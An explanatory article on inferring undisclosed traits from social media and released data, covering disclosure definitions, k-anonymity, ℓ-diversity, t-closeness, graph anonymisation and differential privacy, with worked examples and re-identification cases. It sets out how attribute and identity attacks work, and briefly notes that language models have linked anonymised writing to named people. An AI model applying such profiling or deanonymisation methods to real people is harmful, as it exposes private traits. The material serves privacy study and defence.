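# Inferring Undisclosed Traits from Social Media Activity: Identity Disclosure and Attribute Disclosure

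## The two kinds of disclosure

Attribute inference means predicting a trait that a person never stated, such as age, home town or political leaning, from other data about that person or the people around them. On social media, those data are posts, likes, ratings, follows and friendships. Researchers took their main distinction from official statistics, where the agencies that publish censuses and surveys guard against two kinds of disclosure. In an *identity disclosure*, somebody links a record or account to a known person. In an *attribute disclosure*, somebody learns something new about a person from data, whether or not they have found that person's record.

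The invented account "saltmarsh_wren" has no real name, photograph or stated location. Over two years, its owner complains about a ferry that runs late after night shifts, follows a few pages for ward nurses, jokes about a school exam that her country abolished long ago, and gives five stars to a brand of glucose monitor. An observer who never finds out who she is can still reasonably guess that she is a nurse of about forty who lives in a ferry port and probably has diabetes. If 60 women in the town fit that description, they are her *anonymity set*, the people who fit everything the observer knows about the unnamed account.

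Suppose the observer also learns her name. The name may lead to her street address and employer, and the guess about diabetes is now linked to someone a manager or former husband can find. But the observer had already made the guess without knowing her name.

### Definitions from official statistics

Agencies have used disclosure control methods since the 1960s, according to the review *Statistical Data Privacy* (Slavković and Seeman, 2022). *Disclosure-Limited Data Dissemination* (Duncan and Lambert, 1986), an influential formal treatment, builds on an earlier definition by Tore Dalenius and treats disclosure as a change in what a data user believes about a target. One probability distribution describes the user's beliefs before the release, and a second describes them afterwards. An uncertainty function U assigns each distribution a number, which is larger the less the user knows. The user's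 gain in knowledge is U(before) − U(after).

Duncan and Lambert give the example of 224 American estates worth $10 million or more, which the tax authority had published as a table of counts by size and region. A reader who knows only that a certain heiress is among the 224 should give her a 72.8% chance of being in the lowest size band, because 163 of the estates are there, and a 13.4% chance of being in the top band, at $30 million or more. If the reader also knows that she lived in the Northeast, the chance of the top band drops to 8.9%. The table changes the reader's beliefs about her even though it contains no individual records. Duncan and Lambert conclude that an agency cannot avoid disclosure altogether and can only keep it below an acceptable level, because users learn something about somebody from almost any release.

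A year later, the same two statisticians, Duncan and Lambert, turned to microdata, files with one record per person. *The Risk of Disclosure for Microdata*, the 1987 version of an article they published in 1989, defines identity disclosure as the mere association of a respondent with a record. The chance of a correct link depends on what the intruder already knows. A complete outsider has a 1/N chance with any record in a file of N people. An insider who knows several of the target's traits exactly has a 1/N<sub>x</sub> chance with each matching record, where N<sub>x</sub> is the number of people in the file who share those traits. For saltmarsh_wren, that chance would be 1 in 60.

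Duncan and Lambert also show that a low risk of identity disclosure does not guarantee a low risk of attribute disclosure. An intruder who only wants to identify a record has no reason to prefer one over another, but one who wants to know a salary does better to pick the record closest to the file's average, because the figure will not be far off even if the record belongs to someone else. If a firm's 1,000 employees all earn between 30,000 and 32,000, the intruder has a one in a thousand chance of picking the right record, but any record gives a salary estimate within 2,000 of the truth.

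The terms have changed meaning since then, which can make the older papers confusing. In the 1987 paper, "attribute disclosure" covers only what an intruder learns through a linked record, and learning without a link is "inferential disclosure". Lambert dropped that restriction in a 1993 paper. As Abowd and Woodcock (2001) summarise her definition in *Appendix to Disclosure Limitation in Longitudinal Linked Data*, an attribute disclosure occurs when an intruder believes they have learned something new about a respondent, with or without identification. American agencies nonetheless kept inferential disclosure as a third category. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (1994) lists it separately, for cases where the data let somebody determine a characteristic more accurately than they otherwise could.

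Agencies rarely try to prevent that third kind in microdata. The practitioners' guide *Measuring Risk* gives two reasons: agencies release such files so that researchers can draw inferences, and those inferences usually predict individuals poorly. The first reason concerns the purpose of a survey, and people do not post on social media to provide survey data. The second is an empirical claim about survey files, and it seems much less safe to assume for a site that holds years of one person's posts.

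Lambert's definitions also depend on what the intruder believes, even if the belief is false. She used the term *perceived identification* for an intruder's belief that they have matched a record correctly, and stressed that a false disclosure may harm a person as much as a true one, or more. If saltmarsh_wren bought the glucose monitor for her father, a prospective employer who concludes that she is diabetic will still treat her as diabetic. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007) make the same point in *t-Closeness* about readers of published tables, who may act on a mistaken perception.

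It is hard to infer harm from an accuracy score. Skinner (2012), in *Statistical disclosure risk*, divides the risk into disclosure potential (the ability to achieve a *true* disclosure) and disclosure harm, and argues that statistical science is better suited to assessing the potential. Most published figures on attribute inference likewise measure accuracy. A weak classifier reveals fewer people's true traits, but it can still harm the people it mislabels.

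### The same definitions for social media

The survey by Beigi and Liu (2018), in *Privacy in Social Media*, applies both definitions to online platforms. It represents a snapshot of a platform as T = (G, A, B), where G is the social graph of users and their connections, A is the users' behaviour, such as what they post or rate, and B is their attribute information. The attacker has a list of target users and knows each target's friends and behaviour. An identity disclosure attack maps every target to a known identity, while an attribute disclosure attack infers the targets' attributes.

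The two attacks use the same inputs and differ only in what the attacker tries to recover. Identity disclosure includes matching an anonymous text to its author, while attribute disclosure includes working out a user's location or undisclosed tastes. Neither attack uses a real name as an input, which is why hiding it offers little protection against attribute disclosure.

Social media data are also harder to sort than a table. In a table, statisticians can usually separate *quasi-identifiers* from *sensitive attributes*. Quasi-identifiers are traits, such as birth date or postcode, that name nobody but help to single people out in combination. Sensitive attributes are traits, such as health or sexual orientation, whose exposure can harm a person. Beigi and Liu observe that this division is unclear on social media, so protections built on it, such as k-anonymity (which hides each record among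 at least k − 1 lookalikes), do not transfer directly. For example, the post about the late ferry both narrows down who saltmarsh_wren might be and reveals roughly where she lives.

Since either disclosure can happen without the other, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Observer learns no new trait | Observer learns a new trait |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer does not learn the name** | Neither: an account reposts weather maps, and the observer's guesses about its owner are those they would make about any user of the site. | Attribute only: the observer concludes that saltmarsh_wren has diabetes but cannot tell which of the 60 women she is. |
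| **Observer learns the name** | Identity only: a man recognises a colleague's account, which contains nothing she has not already told him over lunch. | Both: he recognises the account and reads there about a debt she has kept from everyone at work. |

Researchers and statistical agencies differ on how much identity disclosure matters when it reveals no sensitive attribute. Kum, Pathak and colleagues, who design systems for linking health records, hold that it has little potential for harm. Statistical agencies still worry about it, because a single publicised match could discredit a whole survey. It is also unclear how often identity is disclosed without an attribute. Elliot, Mackey and colleagues (2016), in *The Anonymisation Decision-Making Framework*, note that if a dataset covers only criminals, or only people with sexually transmitted diseases, being in it is itself sensitive. Similarly,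 anyone who identifies the person behind an account on a forum for people leaving a religion also learns an attribute of that person.

Elliot and colleagues give an example of attribute disclosure alone. Somebody knows that one of five records is yours, and all five belong to bank managers. They therefore know that you are a bank manager, but not which record is yours. In Saltmarsh_wren's case, by contrast, the observer has the right record, the account, but does not know who owns it. The disclosure can still affect her, because the account is a way to reach her. An advertiser can show her diabetes products through it, and a fraudster can send her a message about a fake recall of her glucose monitor, without either of them knowing her name.

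A teaching example in the tutorial *Privacy Concepts* shows both kinds of disclosure. A mental health dataset contains each participant's age range, gender and political function. A journalist compares these with public information about members of the German parliament, recognises several politicians, and can then read their mental health data.

Beigi and Liu say that attribute disclosure becomes more probable once somebody has accurately identified people. They do not argue the point at length, but Li and colleagues explain that in a published table, an intruder who finds a person's row also gets the sensitive values in it. On social media, a name can also lead to other accounts and public records, where the person may have stated outright what the observer was trying to guess. Identification is therefore a good shortcut to attributes, but it is not required, since the posts, likes and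 friendships used for inference are available either way.

### Stated, leaked and inferred information

A trait can reach an observer in three ways, and users have much more control over some than others. First, information can be *stated*. Jiang, Pei and colleagues (2021), in *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis*, list details that many sites require at sign-up, including name, gender, birth date, education and marital status. Second, information can be *leaked*, when a user publishes it for one purpose and it is used for another. Beigi and Liu give the example of people who share holiday plans on Twitter without realising that a burglar could use them to work out when the house will be empty.

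*Inferred* information is deduced from a user's activity on a site and does not appear in any post. Beigi and Liu say that location, age, and relationships of trust and distrust are easy to infer this way. A user can delete a stated birthday or stop announcing holidays, but an inference is much harder to guard against, because the user does not know which of many harmless-looking actions contributed to it, or whether anyone has made it.

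The parties who make such inferences differ in what they want and what they already know. A platform often has a user's name or telephone number from registration, so only attribute disclosure is at issue. Jiang and colleagues note that sites often share user data with third parties for targeted advertising and recommendations. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, add data from other sources. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control* describes large databases of location histories that phone apps collect and companies sell to marketers, often under the pretence that the data are not personal because a token has replaced each name. In December 2019 the *New York Times* reported on one such database covering 12 million Americans over a few months. Its journalists easily located celebrities, police officers and customers of the sex industry.

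Governments may infer traits to persecute people, a risk that Beigi and Liu mention alongside targeted fraud. Stalkers usually work in the opposite direction from platforms, because they already know the person and want to find the account or address. Official statisticians have long planned for less dangerous intruders than stalkers, and the attack scenarios in Elliot and colleagues include a nosy neighbour and a worker who uses what they know about colleagues. Such people have little computing power but extensive background knowledge, which in Duncan and Lambert's terms makes N<sub>x</sub> small. Researchers also infer traits, sometimes to study populations and sometimes to show that an attack is possible. Much of the public evidence on accuracy comes from researchers, and the accuracy that platforms and brokers achieve in private may be higher or lower.

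### Measuring how well an inference works

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has a trait. If 50 of 1,000 accounts belong to people with diabetes, the base rate is 5%. Inferences about individuals should improve on what the base rate alone provides, but raw accuracy can hide a failure to do so. A program that labels every account "no diabetes" is right 95% of the time without inferring anything from the accounts.

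Two other measures reveal that program's flaw. *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are flagged correctly, and *recall* is the share of true cases that the program flags. Suppose a better program flags 40 of the 1,000 accounts, and 30 of those owners do have diabetes. Its precision is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 out of 50, or 60%. An advertiser may accept low precision because a wasted advertisement costs little, but precision is the measure that matters to the ten people wrongly flagged.

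Many studies instead report the *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random person with the trait above a random person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. With an AUC of 0.8, the classifier would rank the person with the trait higher in about 80 of 100 such pairs.

The AUC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing studies but easy to misread. Suppose the program above, with the same error rates and the same AUC, is run on 10,000 accounts of which only 50 belong to people with diabetes. It still finds 30 of them, but it also flags about 105 people without the condition, because there are now so many more of them. Its precision falls from 75% to about 22%. So even when the AUC for a rare trait is high, most of the people flagged may not have it.

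*Homophily* is the tendency of connected people to resemble one another. If 10% of a site's users smoke but 30% of smokers' friends do, smoking shows homophily on that site, and a user's friend list is evidence about whether that user smokes. This evidence comes from what the friends have revealed about themselves, so the user cannot remove it by deleting their own posts.

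## How a table without names can still reveal a trait

Most research on attribute disclosure without identification began with tables, and an eight-row table can show the main results. Suppose an inland hospital wants to give researchers a file on 800 patients without their names. Eight of them live on the coast, in the invented towns of Port and Cliffe.

| Row | Age | Town | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
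| 1 | 41 | Port | diabetes |
| 2 | 44 | Port | diabetes |
| 3 | 46 | Cliffe | diabetes |
| 4 | 48 | Cliffe | diabetes |
| 5 | 22 | Port | asthma |
| 6 | 27 | Port | epilepsy |
| 7 | 23 | Cliffe | asthma |
| 8 | 29 | Cliffe | epilepsy |

Diagnosis is the sensitive attribute here, and age and town are quasi-identifiers. The woman behind saltmarsh_wren is in row 1. A colleague who knows that she is 41, lives in Port and has been a patient at the hospital can find her row and read her diagnosis, because no other patient from Port is 41.

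In *k-Anonymity* (2002), the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney describes buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars and comparing it with medical data on state employees that an insurance agency had released without names. Six people on the voter list had the governor's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those, only the governor lived in his postcode.

### Hiding the row

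Sweeney's remedy was *k-anonymity*. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values occurs at least k times. Records that share a combination form an *equivalence class*, so each class must contain at least k records. A publisher can achieve this by making values less exact (generalisation) or by leaving some out (suppression). If the hospital replaces each age with a decade and each town with "coast", the eight rows become 4-anonymous.

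| Rows | Age | Region | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40–49 | Coast | diabetes, diabetes, diabetes, diabetes |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 20–29 | Coast | asthma, epilepsy, asthma, epilepsy |

The colleague now finds four matching rows and has a one in four chance of picking the right one. In general, someone who knows only a person's quasi-identifiers cannot pick out that person's record with confidence above 1/k.

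This protection assumes, as Sweeney acknowledges, that the publisher can tell which attributes outsiders might also hold. It can also fail when a publisher releases two versions of the same data. Sweeney gives an example of two 2-anonymous versions of a medical table that are each safe alone. A reader who joins them on the diagnosis column recovers rows that are unique again.

### Learning the trait without the row

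However, the colleague does not need to identify which row belongs to the woman from Port. All four patients in the older class have diabetes, so she does too. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call this a *homogeneity attack* in *ℓ-Diversity*. It is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure, and k-anonymity does not prevent it. Sweeney's own example of a 2-anonymous table contains two classes vulnerable to this attack, a pair of patients with hypertension and a pair with chest pain.

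Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimate how often this would happen by chance. They imagine 60,000 records, grouped into classes of five, and a sensitive attribute with three equally common values. The chance that all five people in a class share a value is 3 × (1/3)<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 classes would be homogeneous, exposing about 740 people. The estimate assumes that the sensitive attribute is independent of the quasi-identifiers. Diagnoses often vary with age, as they do in the hospital's file, so grouping people of similar age makes homogeneous classes more likely.

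The younger class contains two diagnoses, but this does not always protect the people in it. Suppose a neighbour knows that Tom, the 22-year-old from Port, drives a bus, and that the local licensing office bars people with epilepsy from doing so. The neighbour can rule out epilepsy and conclude that Tom has asthma. This is a *background-knowledge attack*. Machanavajjhala and colleagues give the example of a Japanese patient whose class contains only heart disease and viral infections. An acquaintance who knows that heart disease is rare in Japan concludes with near certainty that the patient has an infection. Publishers can hardly plan for each such fact, since they do not know what their readers know.

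### ℓ-diversity

Machanavajjhala and colleagues therefore proposed a rule about the sensitive column itself. A table is *ℓ-diverse* if every equivalence class contains at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest reading, that means ℓ distinct values. A stricter reading uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a class is spread over its values. If p(s) is the share of the class with diagnosis s, entropy ℓ-diversity requires that, in every class,

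−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ.

The entropy of a class is zero if everyone in it has the same diagnosis, and log ℓ if its members are spread evenly over ℓ diagnoses.

The hospital can repair its table by keeping the towns and widening the age bands.

| Rows | Age | Region | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 20–49 | Port | diabetes, diabetes, asthma, epilepsy |
| 3, 4, 7, 8 | 20–49 | Cliffe | diabetes, diabetes, asthma, epilepsy |

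Each class now has three distinct diagnoses, but diabetes takes up half of each class, so the table is only 2.8-diverse by the stricter measure. The entropy of each class in base 2 is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5, and 2<sup>1.5</sup> is about 2.8. The colleague can now give the woman from Port no more than a 50% chance of having diabetes. Tom's neighbour can still rule out epilepsy, but that leaves two cases of diabetes and one of asthma, so the neighbour now leans towards diabetes, which is wrong. A reader needs two such facts to be certain when a class has three diagnoses, and ℓ − 1 when it has ℓ, so a publisher can choose a level of protection without knowing what any particular reader knows.

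The repair makes the table less informative. The first version showed that the coastal patients with diabetes were all in their forties, and a researcher can no longer see that.

### Skewness and similarity

ℓ-diversity takes no account of how common each diagnosis is in the file as a whole. Suppose that 8 of the hospital's 800 patients have epilepsy, a base rate of 1%. In the 4-anonymous version, the class of coastal patients in their twenties has two people with asthma and two with epilepsy. It is 2-diverse by either measure, so a hospital that asked only for 2-diversity would have left it alone. Yet an insurer who knows that a customer is in the file, in their twenties and from the coast can raise its estimate that the customer has epilepsy from 1% to 50%. Even in the 3-diverse version, the estimate rises to 25%.

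Li and colleagues call this a *skewness attack*. They point out that a class with 49 positive test results and one negative is as diverse as a class with one positive and 49 negatives, although almost everyone would rather be in the second. The rule can also be needlessly strict. If the hospital's file recorded only whether each patient had epilepsy, a class in which nobody has it would break the rule, though few patients would mind a reader learning that they do not have it. Every 2-diverse class would need at least one of the eight patients with epilepsy, so the hospital could form no more than eight classes for all 800 patients and would lose most of the detail on age and region.

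Li and colleagues also describe a *similarity attack*, which works when the sensitive values in a class are different but similar in meaning. If three patients in a class have a gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the class is 3-diverse, but a reader still learns that each has a stomach disease. To see how common this is, they took 30,162 American census records, treated occupation as sensitive and sorted the 14 occupations into three groups of related jobs. Of the 21 least-generalised tables that satisfied entropy 2-diversity, 13 had at least one class whose members all had jobs in the same group. In one of those tables, a reader could infer the job group of 916 people.

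### t-closeness

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that compares each class with the whole table. An equivalence class has *t-closeness* if the distance between the distribution of the sensitive attribute in the class and its distribution in the whole table is at most a threshold t. A table has t-closeness if all its classes do.

An observer starts with some belief about a person, revises it after seeing how common each diagnosis is in the whole table, and revises it again after finding the person's class. t-closeness limits only the second revision. Li and colleagues argue that a publisher who releases a table must want readers to learn the overall distribution, since that is what makes the table useful. The insurer may therefore learn that 1% of patients have epilepsy, but should learn little more from knowing which class a customer is in.

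For the distance, Li and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. It treats one distribution as piles of earth and the other as holes, and measures the least work needed to fill the holes. If all values are equally far apart, it comes to half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the class with value i and q<sub>i</sub> is the share of the whole table. Take the class of coastal patients in their twenties and count only two values, epilepsy and anything else. The class has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, and the file has 0.01 and 0.99, so

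D = ½ (|0.5 − 0.01| + |0.5 − 0.99|) = ½ (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.49.

Li and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2, and the class fails both by a wide margin. Merging all eight coastal patients into one class would give two cases in eight and a distance of 0.24, which is still too high. If the hospital then added two inland patients without epilepsy to the class, the share would fall to 20% and the distance to 0.19, which meets the 0.2 threshold.

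The distance can also reflect how similar the values are, which addresses the similarity attack. In a table of nine salaries from 3,000 to 11,000, Li and colleagues measure the gap between two salaries by how many steps apart they are in the ranking. A class with the three lowest salaries is 0.375 from the whole table, while a class with salaries of 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000 is 0.167 from it. Both classes would look equally safe if we only counted distinct values, because each has three.

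T-closeness doesn't stop anyone from finding a person's row, because it sets no minimum class size. Suppose a man of 87 is the only patient of that age in the hospital's file, and he does not have epilepsy. He forms a class of one, in which the share of patients with epilepsy is 0 and the share without it is 1. The class's distance from the whole file is 0.01, so it easily passes on this attribute, yet anyone who knows his age can find his row. If the file also records the date of each visit, they can learn when he visited. Li and colleagues therefore suggest using t-closeness together with k-anonymity.

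The limit on attribute disclosure is also loose when a trait is rare. A threshold of 0.2 lets the insurer's estimate rise from 1% to 21%. Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that rises from 1% to 11% and from 40% to 50% both count as a distance of 0.1, though the first makes the trait eleven times as likely. This seems a serious weakness, because many of the traits that people most want to hide are rare.

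### Why the methods transfer badly to social media

All three methods require the publisher to know in advance which columns are quasi-identifiers and which are sensitive. Experts can get this wrong even for a fairly simple file. Harvard and MIT released data on 476,532 students from their online course platform, EdX, in a form meant to be 5-anonymous. They protected 17 sets of attributes separately. One set was the list of courses a student had taken. Each of the others covered a single course and included the student's gender, birth year, country and number of forum posts in that course.

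Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, combined the sets and found that 7.1% of the students were unique. Some of those matches are doubtful because many students had left out personal details, but 1.9% were unique whatever the missing details might be. The list of courses alone singled out 245 students. Cohen suspects that the publishers grouped the students correctly by course list and then broke the grouping by deleting rows. Slavković and Seeman list this sensitivity to later processing as a general weakness of such methods.

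Cohen then searched the professional network LinkedIn for 135 of the students and matched three, with an estimated confidence of 90 to 95%. Each of the three had enrolled in a course and not completed it. For two of them, the certificates listed on their LinkedIn profiles matched only one record in the EdX file, which also showed the course they had given up. The third match also required a personal detail. Of the 7,251 students who had posted in the forums, 120 had a unique combination of post counts across the courses, although each count looks harmless by itself.

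On a social media site, a single post can belong in both kinds of column, as saltmarsh_wren's complaint about the late ferry does. Even free text can act as a quasi-identifier. *AgentDoxx* (2026) describes studies in which large language models linked anonymised writing to named people.

A cautious publisher might respond by treating every attribute as a quasi-identifier. But that leaves no separate sensitive column, so, as Cohen points out, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness reduce to k-anonymity. Cohen also proves that k-anonymity can fail even then, if the software hides no more than it has to. A reader can infer some of what was hidden, because the software would not have replaced two postcodes with their shared prefix unless they differed. The proof uses specially constructed data, and Cohen did not test the attack on the software that publishers use, so it is unclear how much the attack matters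 in practice.

Long records are a more practical obstacle. Aggarwal (2005), in *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality*, supposes that a publisher blurs every attribute until each value covers half the population. If the attributes are independent, a combination of d values matches 0.5<sup>d</sup> of all people. In a country of 300 million, a combination of 25 values matches about nine people on average, so almost everyone shares their combination with someone else. With 35 values the average is below 0.01, and by Aggarwal's formula fewer than 1 in 200 of the combinations that match anyone match a second person. Even with six billion people, only about 1 in 12 would. Anderson's remark in *Inference Control* that 33 bits are enough to identify a human rests on the same arithmetic, since 2<sup>33</sup> is about 8.6 billion.

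Real attributes are correlated, which slows the decline, but Aggarwal found that a very large fraction of records in correlated data still broke the rule. Two years of posts contain far more than 35 distinguishing details. Aggarwal concludes that a publisher of such data must either suppress most of it or give up the desired anonymity. Researchers re-identified Netflix subscribers from their film ratings, which were long records of this kind.

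A deeper problem with t-closeness is that applying it to a whole site would leave very little of some users' posts intact. It works by weakening the link between quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes that attribute inference depends on. The publisher would therefore have to edit posts until people who write about night shifts or review glucose monitors had roughly the same mix of diagnoses as everyone else. Finding more lookalikes for saltmarsh_wren would not help either. She already has 59, far more than the EdX publishers aimed for, and the observer still concludes that she probably has diabetes.

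### Anonymising a friendship graph

Researchers have nonetheless adapted k-anonymity to social media, mostly to protect graphs of who is connected to whom. Liu and Terzi (2008), in *Towards Identity Anonymization on Graphs*, consider an attacker who knows a person's *degree*, the number of connections that person has. A graph is *k-degree anonymous* if every user has the same degree as at least k − 1 others.

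Suppose a graph has six users whose degrees are 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Anyone who knows that Ana has three friends can find her, since nobody else has three. If the publisher adds one false friendship, between a user with two friends and a user with one, the degrees become 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and the graph is 2-degree anonymous.

Liu and Terzi do this for large graphs. Their algorithm first finds the list of degrees that satisfies the rule with the smallest total increase, then tries to build a graph with those degrees that keeps all or nearly all of the original connections. Connecting everyone to everyone would also satisfy the rule, but the resulting graph would be useless for research.

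The method protects only against an attacker who knows nothing but degrees. Someone who also knows that two of Ana's friends are friends with each other may still find her. Beigi and Liu list stricter versions, such as k-neighbourhood anonymity, in which a user's lookalikes must also match in how their friends are connected to each other.

Liu and Terzi distinguish identity disclosure from *link disclosure*, which exposes a sensitive relationship, and *content disclosure*, which exposes the data attached to a user. Their method addresses only identity disclosure. They argue that once the graph disguises everyone's identity, there is no need to hide sensitive relationships, but the homogeneity attack suggests otherwise. If the graph comes with group memberships, and both users with three friends belong to a support group for gamblers, an observer who knows that Ana has three friends learns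 that she belongs to the group without finding out which user she is.

The graph also keeps most of the evidence from homophily. The method changes as few connections as possible, so most of a user's published friends are real friends and are still evidence about the user. In the six-user graph, five of the six published friendships are real.

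## When a correct guess counts as a disclosure

An observer who reads saltmarsh_wren's review of a glucose monitor can guess that she has diabetes without seeing her medical record. The guess relies on the general pattern that many people who review glucose monitors have diabetes. Researchers disagree about whether a correct guess like this violates her privacy. Much of the disagreement concerns a definition that the statistician Tore Dalenius gave in 1977.

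### Dalenius's definition and Dwork's objection

According to Dalenius, a release of statistics discloses something about a person if it lets anyone determine a value for that person more accurately than they could without it. A subcommittee of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology adopted this definition in 1978. It is very broad, since it covers people who didn't take part in the survey and values the survey didn't ask about. A health survey could disclose something about saltmarsh_wren even if no interviewer had spoken to her.

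The subcommittee warned that demanding zero risk would end a large proportion of releases. *How Does Differential Privacy Limit Disclosure Risk?* (Bailie, Gong and Meng, 2024) quotes a similar remark by Dalenius, that arguably "elimination of disclosure is possible only by elimination of statistics".

In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork treated the definition as a goal: nobody should learn anything about an individual from a database that they could not learn without it. She proved that no useful database can meet this goal for every kind of background knowledge an observer might have. In her example, a database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and an observer already knows that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The observer can then work out her exact height, whether or not she is in the database.

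The proof generalises this trick. Suppose a hospital is about to publish its number of patients, and nobody outside can predict whether the number will be odd or even. An insider tells an observer that it will be odd if a certain patient has epilepsy and even if he does not. The observer cannot use the hint until the hospital publishes the number, which then reveals the diagnosis. Publishing slightly inaccurate figures does not solve the problem, because an insider can devise a hint that still works despite small errors.

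Few observers have an insider who helps this much. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) call their adversary "arguably contrived" and say that the result is no reason to give up on limiting disclosure. The theorem rules out absolute protection, but it does not show whether more ordinary predictions are harmful.

### What differential privacy limits

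Dwork proposed to limit something narrower, the difference that one person's record makes. Let K be a procedure that answers questions about a dataset with some randomness. K is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two datasets D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D<sub>1</sub>) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[K(D<sub>2</sub>) ∈ S].

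A smaller ε gives stronger protection. If ε is 0.05, then e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.05, so one person's record can make any outcome at most about 5% more likely. An insurer who consults the database is therefore almost as likely to accept a customer who took part as if she had stayed out. Dwork acknowledges that a harmful disclosure can still occur. The promise is that the customer's own data will not cause it and that she could not have prevented it by staying out.

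A common way to achieve this is to add random noise to each answer. One person can change a count by at most one, so noise with an average size of 1/ε is enough, which is 20 when ε is 0.05.

Suppose researchers survey 20,000 people who have reviewed glucose monitors and find that 8,000 of them have diabetes. They publish that count with noise of this size. Before the survey, an observer would have given a woman of saltmarsh_wren's age a 10% chance of having diabetes. Knowing that she reviewed a monitor, the observer now gives her a 40% chance. The noise typically shifts that figure by only a tenth of a percentage point.

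Now suppose she was one of the 20,000 and the observer knows everyone else's answer. If the researchers had published the exact count, the observer could subtract the others' total and learn her answer. With the noise, a published count higher than the others' total is only weak evidence that she answered yes. It multiplies the odds by at most e<sup>0.05</sup>, which raises the observer's estimate from 40% to about 41%.

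Differential privacy limits only this last step, because the rise from 10% to 40% would have happened without her record. Bailie and colleagues describe the guarantee as covering information unique to her, which no one could learn from the other records or from any knowledge of the population.

That protection is still valuable, because ordinary statistics can expose people's own records. *Research highlights*, by the privacy blogger Ted, describes a theorem by Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showing that an attacker can rebuild part of a dataset from many reasonably accurate statistics about it. Researchers who tried this on the published tables of the 2010 American census found that they could reconstruct more than 97 million records with certainty. Such an attack recovers what people wrote on their own forms, which almost nobody in this dispute would call a mere inference.

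### The case that inference is not a violation

In 2021, ten experts on differential privacy and cryptography, including Dwork, published an open letter about the American census. Kenny and colleagues had predicted the race and ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were about as accurate with differentially private census data as with the older data, and they concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

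Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, replied that the system was meant to produce this result. They compare it to the discovery that smoking causes cancer. If we learn that Mr S, who is 40, smokes, we can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. Scientists established the link before he was born, so they cannot have violated his privacy. They write, "To conclude otherwise is to define science to be a privacy attack." They add that the prediction depends on its inputs. It changes if Mr S turns out not to smoke, just as a prediction of ethnicity can change when a voter moves house.

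Castelluccia (2016) draws a similar line between "public" inferences, which rest on a large population, and "private" ones about an individual or a small group. He would prevent only the private ones. His intuition is that a breach means learning how somebody *differs* from the population, so outliers most need protection. Ji, Lipton and Elkan (2014), in *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning*, also distinguish individual privacy from population privacy. Revealing that a patient has a genetic condition violates individual privacy, while revealing that members of the patient's family are highly susceptible to it might violate population privacy. They use "privacy" only for the individual kind, because people cannot easily protect themselves from what others reveal.

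The smoking example is a strong defence of publishing the pattern, because a rule that stopped researchers from learning that smoking causes cancer would be absurd. It seems a much weaker defence of everything people might then do with the pattern. Someone who applies a prediction from name and neighbourhood to a particular voter then holds a belief about that voter and can act on it, although Bun and colleagues say that such a prediction "is not about the individual".

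The example of Mr S is also an easy case, because somebody has already told us that he smokes, and we infer only a raised risk of a disease he may never get. Saltmarsh_wren, by contrast, has a condition now and has chosen not to mention it, and the observer infers it from a review she wrote for another purpose. Ji and colleagues' reason is that people cannot protect themselves from an inference, but that hardly makes the inference less harmful.

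### Learning individual traits from protected data

Cormode (2011), in *Personal privacy vs population privacy*, argues that data can meet the definition of differential privacy and still let an attacker infer individuals' private attributes accurately. In a 2010 talk, Cormode, Procopiuc and colleagues explained how they did this with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that treats each observable trait as separate evidence. For a person with observable traits t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>m</sub>, it picks the value s of the hidden trait that maximises

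Pr[s] × Pr[t<sub>1</sub> | s] × … × Pr[t<sub>m</sub> | s].

If s is "has diabetes", the first term is the base rate of diabetes, and each later term is the share of people with diabetes who have a particular observable trait. An attacker can estimate all these terms from counts, and a publisher can release the counts with differential privacy.

Cormode and colleagues predicted occupation in one public dataset and income in another. In both, the classifier was clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common value, and more accurate still for the roughly one-tenth of people whose predictions had the highest confidence. The noise made little difference because it hides the effect of one person, and one person has almost no effect on a correlation across thousands. An attacker still cannot be sure which predictions are right, and the method works best when the hidden trait has only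 a few possible values.

Cormode and colleagues accept that differential privacy was "behaving as advertised", since the attacker would have learned the same about a person who was not in the data. But they object that an attacker would never spend the money and effort to gather records on thousands of people, and a publisher who releases the counts gives that attacker the patterns almost for free. This is a disclosure by Dalenius's definition, and they conclude that a publisher cannot simply apply differential privacy and stop thinking about what the release reveals.

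### Linked records

Another reply is that people's data can be connected. The 41% in the survey example rests on the assumption that saltmarsh_wren's answer affects only her own record. But suppose a ferry's crew of 100 share cabins, and an infection reaches either all of them or none. A health agency publishes the number of infected people in the port, again with an ε of 0.05 and noise of about 20. An observer who knows how many people outside the crew are infected can usually tell whether the total includes an extra 100.

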